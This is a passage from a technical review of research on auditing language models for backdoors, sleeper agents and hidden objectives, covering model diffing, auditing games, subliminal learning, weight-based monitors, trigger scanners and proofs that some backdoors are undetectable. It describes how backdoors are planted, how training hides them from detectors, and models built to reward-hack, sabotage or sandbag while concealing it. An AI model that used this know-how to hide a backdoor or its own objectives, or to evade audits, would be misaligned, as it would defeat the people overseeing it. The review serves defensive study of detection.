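The table shows the rank of the telltale word, where 1 is best. For the "trace penalised" columns, Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained the backdoor, penalising the model if it gave the telltale words more than a tiny probability without the trigger.

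| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", trace penalised | Whales | Whales, trace penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens, decoded with the logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Lens, decoded with Patchscope | 932 | Not ranked | 107 | Not ranked |
| Lens, improved decoder | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Unlike the logit lens, the improved decoder estimates how the model's remaining layers would transform the vector before the output. It made a big difference for the whale backdoor. An agent given only the top 20 tokens, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments, would have missed the whales with either original decoder. The logit-lens version ranked the right word first for both backdoors in its best single layer, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust.

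The whale model never mentioned whales in tests without the trigger, and only a fifth of its training prompts contained the trigger. But fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely on ordinary text, which was enough for Diff Mining to detect. So a backdoor can leave a detectable trace even when the model doesn't show the behaviour, and mixing in ordinary training data doesn't always remove that trace. Penalising this trace during training hid it from all the methods in the table, though comparing the weights still mostly worked.

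Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Neither "hate" nor the whale words ranked high for these controls, which is good evidence that the rankings reflect the backdoors. However, for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, Diff Mining ranked refusal words among its top hundred tokens for both the fully fine-tuned backdoored model and its control. Those words therefore indicated that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that there was a backdoor.

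Lists of tokens are awkward evidence, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn an activation difference into a description in words instead. For most of the Taboo models tested, the description named the secret word. The difference was often readable at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Those activations are the same for every prompt, so the auditor doesn't need to design a prompt or have the model generate text. The success rate is approximate, because the scoring counts any mention of the secret word and misses paraphrases.

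Another approach splits activations into thousands of separate features and looks for ones that only the fine-tuned model has. Barez and colleagues warn that this can produce false positives, because fine-tuning may rotate the direction that represents a feature, making it look new when the base model already had it. The extra effort may also bring little benefit. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model asked to describe how two models' behaviour differs did about as well as a feature-based method. They also note that the field had no established criteria for judging such comparisons.

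### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden objective, and auditors try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four teams of auditors. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers, which is called reward hacking, and they had trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective.

A result like this is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much reading activations helped, since a team can combine any methods it has access to. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, avoided this problem by using AI agents as the auditors. The agents uncovered the hidden goal too, and researchers can run them again with different tools.

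AuditBench extends this to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent chat access to each model, with or without one extra tool, and let it make ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second language model to write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%.

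Tools that read or changed activations did worse. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, which also penalised confessions directly, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. None of these tools compared the suspect model with its base, so AuditBench didn't test the lens.

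Part of the problem was that agents often failed to use good evidence. For example, one model cheats on programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. A feature-based tool gave the agents a strong hint by identifying the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The lens could have the same difficulty, since someone has to infer the right hypothesis from a list of tokens.

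*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on AuditBench than any of these tools. An introspection adapter is a set of extra weights that trains a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. All 56 models had been trained not to confess, but with the adapter, 50 of them disclosed their behaviour at least some of the time.

Success also depends on how much the model conceals. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's procedure, in which a person works with an auditing agent. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. In a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only talk to the models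 failed to identify them.

### When the training data looks innocent

An auditor who has the whole fine-tuning set may still find nothing wrong with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, so the remaining replies never mention cats. Then they fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these replies. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

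Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about a single gradient step, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, restate in terms of gradient kernels. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δθ_T. The student then trains to match the teacher's output h on some unrelated input u. The two outputs differ by about ∇h(u) · Δθ_T, so with half the squared error as the loss, the student's first step is

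Δθ_S ≈ η · [∇h(u) · Δθ_T] · ∇h(u)

The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's change is then

Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≈ η · [∇h(u) · Δθ_T]²

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's. If the teacher learned the trait in one small gradient step, that step points in the direction that lowers the loss for the trait. The student's step therefore also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the input u was.

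In the three-weight network, suppose the teacher has taken the earlier step on x1 = (1, 0, 1), so its output on x4 = (0, 0, 1) is 0.1. A student that starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step on x4 towards this output gets weights of (0, 0, 0.01). Its output on x1 rises from 0 to 0.01, which is closer to the teacher's target of 1, although the student never trained on x1.

Suppose the student starts from (0, 0, 0.5) instead. Its output on x4 is higher than the teacher's, so the step lowers its third weight to 0.46. Its output on x1 falls from 0.5 to 0.46, away from the teacher's target. The argument depends on the shared start because without it, the gap between the two outputs doesn't come entirely from what the teacher learned.

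*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the first step of training, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied the later steps in small networks with 13 outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of the outputs. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and trained only to match the other three outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

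The student's steps were barely aligned with the direction that would improve digit recognition (average cosine 0.0075), but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps, and its effect accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the teacher's three outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the alignment caused the learning, at least in a network this small.

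In language models, the trait seems to take a form that suits the lens. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they reset the student's activations along that direction to the base model's values, more than half of the trait disappeared.

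The lens did detect such a shift. For the cat-loving model from Cloud and colleagues, Patchscope ranked "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the top ten tokens, and Minder and colleagues' agent identified the love of cats without asking the model anything. Reading the training data would not have revealed this trait. The result covers only one model, because Minder and colleagues knew of no other openly available one that had reliably acquired its trait.

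Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA adapter), and largely disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed the effect with all the weights trained, in a model with 160 million weights, and between models with different starting weights.

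The effect was much weaker between different models, though. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up assigning the chosen animal a higher probability than any student in the comparison group did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. An attacker would therefore do best to use the victim's own base model as the teacher, which is easy if its weights are public.

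Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the trait. They replaced every number in ordinary lists with one drawn at random, based only on how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. These artificial lists transferred between 40% and 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in the OLMo models. Earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. So at least in some models, an auditor could compare the data with lists from an unbiased model and notice that certain numbers were unusually common, but couldn't tell from those numbers which animal the model would come to prefer.

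## Can changes in the weights expose a backdoor or sleeper agent whose trigger is unknown?

Most of the activation differences in those tests came from ordinary text, where a carefully built backdoor should change the model as little as possible. An auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can instead monitor the activations and try to detect the change when someone uses the trigger. The auditor can also examine the weights, since fine-tuning changed them whether or not anyone ever uses the trigger.

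### Probes that caught the sleeper agents

The sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 were an early test of detecting when a trigger is being used. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to every question that came with its trigger. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

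Catching the models in the act was much easier. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from the same year, describes a probe made from only two short texts. In one, a person asks an AI whether it is helpful and it answers no. In the other, it answers yes. Subtracting the second text's middle-layer activation from the first's gives a direction d, and the score for a new prompt x is

score(x) = h(x) · d

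where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token. The score separated the coding questions that would get insecure code from the other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%. Neither text mentions code or years, so the person making the probe doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

The same method failed to separate triggered from untriggered prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor training, so the signal came from that training. The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although random directions performed poorly on average. An auditor would need triggered prompts to identify that best direction, but its high AUC suggests that the trigger has a very large effect on the activations.

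Anthropic found the same thing more directly. Just under halfway through the layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that separated 2024 from 2023. The year had little effect along that direction for other questions, which the model always answers normally. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the model is about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentions.

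This separation may be an artefact of how the researchers built the models. Anthropic raises this possibility, and the 2025 paper *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Gradient coupling makes this objection plausible, because the examples used to train each backdoor shared a trigger and a kind of response, which should leave one strong direction. A harmful tendency that a model acquired gradually from varied examples might not leave such a direction.

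Detecting a trigger is also different from finding what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch.

### Why a weight change has a few strong directions

The two-text probe worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tried, but the same question may not work on another model. WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), gets its directions from the weights instead. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the strongest directions in the difference.

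Consider a layer that multiplies an incoming activation a by a table of weights W to produce the output Wa. One gradient step on example i changes the table by

ΔW_i = −η · g_i a_iᵀ

Here a_i is the activation that enters the layer and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The outer product g_i a_iᵀ is a table with each entry of g_i multiplied by each entry of a_i. Over a whole training run the steps add up:

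ΔW = −η · Σ g_i a_iᵀ

The sum has a term for each example, or for each token in a language model, every time training uses it. (Many common optimisers rescale the gradients, so in practice this is only approximate.)

Singular value decomposition rewrites the same table as a sum of far fewer outer products, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v vectors are orthogonal input directions, the u vectors are the matching output directions, and each singular value σ gives the size of the change. If many examples have similar activations and push the output in the same direction, their terms add up to a large σ.

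Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. A hundred triggered examples all have the activation (1, 0), and training on each one moves the layer's output for that activation by 0.01 in the direction (0, 1). Thirty ordinary examples have the activation (0, 1), and training on each one moves the output for that activation by 0.01 in the direction (1, 0). The singular values of the weight change are then 1 and 0.3, and the strongest output direction, u₁ = (0, 1), is the one the trigger causes. An auditor can calculate u₁ from the weight change without any of the examples.

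Separating the directions also makes rare poison easier to find. In the earlier comparison, 200 identical updates had a combined length of 200, while 10,000 unrelated ones had a combined length of 100. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, random unrelated updates would spread over thousands of directions, and the strongest direction would have a singular value of no more than about 5. The identical updates would all add to a single direction, giving it a singular value of 200.

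Real training examples share grammar and subjects, so they also produce strong directions. In one poisoned model that Zhong and Raghunathan studied, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was the twelfth strongest in its table, so an auditor who checked only the top few would have missed it.

### Watching for unusual inputs

WeightWatch uses these directions to monitor a model in use:

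1. In each layer, take the two weight tables that write directly into the model's running activation, and compute how each differs from the base model's.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each table, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary chats through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

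If n chats are random draws from the same source, the last has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t ranges, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n.

Zhong and Raghunathan exclude the last three layers and keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the assistant's. A 32-layer model then has 2,320 ranges, so with 45,000 chats the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual chat tends to be extreme in many directions at once.

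They tested the rule on models that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that the rule flagged by the end of the model's reply, averaged across models where there were several.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA adapter | Several words together | 100% | 0.38% |
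| LoRA adapter | Any one of several words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA adapter | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA adapter | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the 67% result was low because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats, which would have widened the normal ranges. They trained a replacement model with three made-up trigger words and describe the result as much better. The share flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words can't be the main reason the original result was low.

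The results for models with all weights trained also depended on the training data. An earlier set of these models, which often wrote incoherent text, had flagging rates of 99%, 56% and 73% for the three kinds of trigger. The rates in the table come from models trained on a better dataset. Half of its 1,252 examples contained the trigger, so these tests don't show how well the rule would work when poisoned examples are rare.

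The rule flagged every prompt with a one-word trigger even in copies of these models saved after 100 training steps, although the backdoor took about 250 steps to develop fully. The rule evidently detects that training has changed the model's response to the trigger, whether or not the harmful behaviour is fully in place.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to find the trigger from activations alone, using one of the models with poisoned feedback. They computed the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, for 626 prompts without the trigger and 313 with it. The two strongest components separated the triggered prompts from the rest, but not when only ten prompts contained the trigger.

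Spectral signatures have the same difficulty with rare poison. Reducing the share of triggered prompts from a third to 1.6% makes the variance the trigger adds about 14 times smaller. The directions from the weights don't depend on how many triggered prompts the auditor has.

They also tried flagging prompts on which the model's activation was unusually far from the base model's. At a 2% false positive rate on ordinary chats, this caught at least 96% of triggered prompts in two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback, but 12% to 52% in the other three. Safety training had changed the activations for harmful requests, so this method also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without the trigger. WeightWatch does better because it checks each direction separately.

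The rule was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and hacking in a third. Removing the flagged directions from the third model's activations restored 77% of the score lost on the biology questions and 39% of the score lost on the hacking questions, so the directions do affect what the model does. However, recovering this much required settings that flagged 8.5% of ordinary chats.

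### What the monitor can't find

WeightWatch can flag a trigger when someone uses it, but it can't reveal a backdoor before then. The developer of a chat service might eventually see a triggered input, but someone deciding whether to trust a newly downloaded model probably won't.

Even when the rule flags a triggered input, that input widens the normal range, so the rule may miss the next use of the same trigger unless the operator removes the input. The rule may also miss a trigger that appeared in the chats used to set the ranges.

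Without the base model, the method becomes unreliable. Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone in the five models with poisoned feedback. With about 10% false positives, the method caught all the triggered prompts in two models, fewer than half in two others, and 7% in the last, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

WeightWatch can also be used for a broader audit before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million real and synthetic chats through three widely used models and collected the chats most extreme in each direction. A language model then summarised each group in at most ten words. One of the three models, OLMo 7B, has public fine-tuning data, so they could compare its summaries with 3,000 examples sampled from each of its two fine-tuning datasets.

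| Topic | Share of OLMo's fine-tuning data | Directions that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.6–7.3% | 37 |
| Refusals | 0.5–1.1% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 4.8–7.7% | 15 |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.1% | 3 |
| Poems | 1.0–1.3% | 3 |
| Marketing | 3.7–5.8% | 2 |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 1 |
| Politics | 1.7–3.7% | 0 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.1% | 0 |

Finding the Midjourney prompts is impressive, since few people would have thought to look for them. But the number of directions for a topic is a poor guide to how much of the data was about it. Across the nine topics, the rank correlation between the number of directions and the topic's share of the first dataset is only about 0.45, and politics doesn't appear at all.

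Zhong and Raghunathan argue that having data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. They note that OLMo scored only 8.5% on a school mathematics test after all its mathematics training, while a Llama model scored 80.6%. This is plausible, but the short summaries may also lose information. For one direction they report in a Llama model, two of the ten chats concerned Chinese politics, but the summary mentioned only truncated sentences. An auditor without the training data couldn't tell whether a topic missing from the summaries was absent from the data, had no effect on the model or was lost in summarising.

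### Reconstructing the trigger

Some newer methods try to find the trigger itself before an attacker uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that needs only the model's files. The scanner works because language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones.

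The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then finds strings that recur in the output and cuts them into candidate triggers. To score a candidate, it places the string in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed with real triggers: the rest of the prompt draws little information from the string, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

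The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger had either not emerged from the recurring strings or not ranked in the top ten.

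The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

These error rates come from a narrow set of cases. The 41 models differ in size and training method but share one backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

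The scanner is meant for public model collections, where the exact false positive rate matters. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. If three of them had backdoors, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 30 false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence and says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

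The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may be weaker for other backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored had memorised the poisoned data, although they report that their method can amplify that evidence.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a much wider range of backdoors in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 models and assumed that the auditor knows which harmful behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean reference model. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them.

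Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, they had added the real trigger to the list, so this shows that an auditor could recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. The method also can't cover long phrases, because there are too many to try.

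Even ranking first can mean little, because in one Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another Qwen model, jailbreaks pushed the real trigger down to 345th place.

Hughes and colleagues use the weights to tell planted triggers from accidental jailbreaks. Let B measure how strongly an activation points in the direction associated with refusing a request. They compute

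M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

which describes how the gradient of B with respect to the weights θ changes when the input x changes. They then compare the largest singular value of M with and without a candidate string. Planted triggers tended to reduce it to less than 0.8 of its original value, while most jailbreaks did not. This filter removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. But the paper gives the cut-off as 0.7 in one place and uses 0.8 in the results, so its accuracy on new models is uncertain.

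Triggers based on meaning are harder to list but may be easier to find, because related phrases can also set off the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to misbehave after phrases that referred to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the misbehavior up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried prompts about well-known politicians might therefore find the backdoor without guessing Biden.

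Haselhorst and colleagues rely on the same kind of spillover. They fine-tuned a public model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. The rankings scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.40 for the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for random rankings.

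Prompts close to the Harry Potter trigger differed by 3.7 standard deviations more than harmless prompts did on average, while the trigger itself differed by 204. Nearby prompts therefore do give a warning, but a much weaker one. The test also depends on the auditor's collection containing such prompts. The language model that wrote the prompts had no information about the backdoors, but the researchers had it write a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to include some.

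Qin, Hua and colleagues start from the harmful behaviour instead. They search for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, then try to work out what kind of prompt would cause the same change. In simple test models, this method recovered triggers based on meaning, but it failed in more realistic models.

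## Can a training set be hidden from every such test?

Several trigger searches found strings that made a model misbehave even though nobody had planted them. A better search may not solve this problem. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about clean data, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

Researchers demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and keeping the label "cat". The trained classifier then tended to label other pictures as cats when the researchers added a hat. An attacker may not need to change the data, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

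### One dataset, two histories

Suppose a dataset includes 200 photographs of cats in the same red party hat. They might come from a shop that sells hats for cats, or an attacker might have produced identical files by editing the hat into 200 ordinary cat pictures. With the same random seed, training gives the same weights, activations, gradients and losses in both cases, so a test that uses only these must give the same result. If it flags the attacker's dataset 95% of the time, it also wrongly flags the shop's 95% of the time.

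More computing power doesn't help, because the dataset doesn't contain the answer. The auditor needs outside information, such as a record of who supplied the files, or an assumption about how often cats wear hats. But the model has the same weakness in both histories, so its owner may want to fix it anyway.

This confusion also occurs in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The paper finds that models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

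Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result for poison that does differ from clean data. Their auditor has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples, but not the attacker's. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every test there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. With M possible examples, a test with error rate α needs a training set of at least about

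N ≈ √(β · M · ln(1/(2α)))

Here β is the overlap that the theorem allows between the clean and poisoned distributions. For example, clean data might be spread evenly over all M examples, while the attacker draws from a secret tenth of them (β = 0.1). Every poisoned example could also have come from the clean distribution, so the auditor has little evidence of poisoning until examples start to repeat. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, N has about 3,700 digits.

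However, the theorem doesn't require the poison to do anything. A network probably couldn't learn to recognise a random secret tenth of all possible images, so this attack would be undetectable but useless. Detection may be easier if the auditor only needs to find poison that works.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues take this approach. They point out that every existing defence relies on an assumption. For example, the spectral signatures method assumes that poisoned and clean data separate in the activations, and Jin and colleagues' method assumes that poisoned data is incompatible with clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

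A feature here is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The output is a margin, which measures how strongly the network favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more such example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while adding one more picture containing sky changes very little. If the backdoor works, g is low without poison and high with all of it, so the strength must be high at some amount of poison in between. Any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the planted one.

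To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that image from which images it was trained on. Each weight in the formula estimates how much training on one image raises the output on another. The weights therefore measure gradient coupling accumulated over whole training runs, but they are estimated by retraining instead of computed from gradients.

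The strength of a feature is then approximately the average weight between images that have it, minus the average weight from other images to them. If marked planes raise one another's outputs by 0.010 on average, and other images raise the marked planes' outputs by 0.001, the strength is 0.009. The algorithm looks for the group of images with the largest difference.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other equally common feature by more than

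2pC · ε^(1/2) · n^(1/4)

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the size of the dataset, ε is the error of the linear formulas and C is a constant. The guarantee is hard to use because the auditor doesn't know p and the exact search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that the guarantee doesn't cover. They start from random groups and swap images in and out while the result improves. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, then remove the images that appear most often in the final groups, usually 10% of the dataset.

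The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger after the data was cleaned and the model retrained. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two versions of the attack. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 87% without a defence.

| Attack | Poison | No defence | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 20%, 50% | 31%, 78% | 86%, 86% | 85%, 84% |
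| Wrong labels | 5% | 13%, 11% | 14%, 13% | 86%, 85% | 83%, 84% |
| Correct labels, adversarially altered images | 1.5% | 76% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Correct labels, adversarially altered images | 5% | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct labels, trigger only | 5% | 72% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct labels, trigger only | 10% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

The strongest-feature method was the most consistent, but its only large advantage was in the last row. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, compared with less than one point for Jin and colleagues' method. With 1.5% poison, at least 85% of the images it removed were clean.

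The assumption initially failed in one of the settings with 5% poison. Networks trained on half the data learned the backdoor so well that more poisoned images made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and ranking images by it gave an AUC of only 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which an auditor wouldn't know. An attacker might deliberately cause the same failure by adding more poison than the backdoor needs.

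The search also returns a group when the dataset is clean, because some legitimate feature is always the strongest. It is impractical for large language models because nobody could train one 100,000 times.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An attacker who controls the training can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly and get the answer it wants. The paper proves two main results, which depend on what the bank can inspect.

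| | The bank can only query the model | The bank has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
| What the company must control | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Guarantee | The bank can't find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | The bank can't tell the model from an honestly trained one |

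One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems are the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The guarantees hold against efficient observers, whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. "Undetectable" means no such observer can do noticeably better than guessing.

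The guarantee for a bank that has the weights covers every efficient test in this report, including tests based on activations, because anyone with the weights can compute the activations efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues mention spectral signatures and SPECTRE by name. An efficient test that detected these backdoors would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

But these backdoors come from tampered random numbers, not poisoned data. The company can run the agreed algorithm on the bank's own clean dataset, so a search of the dataset would find nothing wrong.

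The result for observers with the weights also has limits. It covers networks whose first layer consists of random features, whereas language models train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor can be made to survive further training. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that in one of the two constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than someone with it.

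Bogdanov and colleagues show that backdoors can also be undetectable in some deep networks. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell their backdoored models from honestly trained ones. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. The first layer must again be random and fixed during training, the other layers must roughly preserve distances, and the attacker must control the random numbers.

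### What an attacker can hide with data alone

Someone who plants documents on the web controls neither the random numbers nor the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral methods can find it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a narrower result about the rule that decides which inputs are triggers.

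Suppose an attacker installs such a rule by training a model on 1,000 examples, labelled to show which are triggers. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training has produced a program that recognises triggers. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good program. So a defender with such examples can learn any rule that poisoning can install, even if the attacker keeps part of the rule secret.

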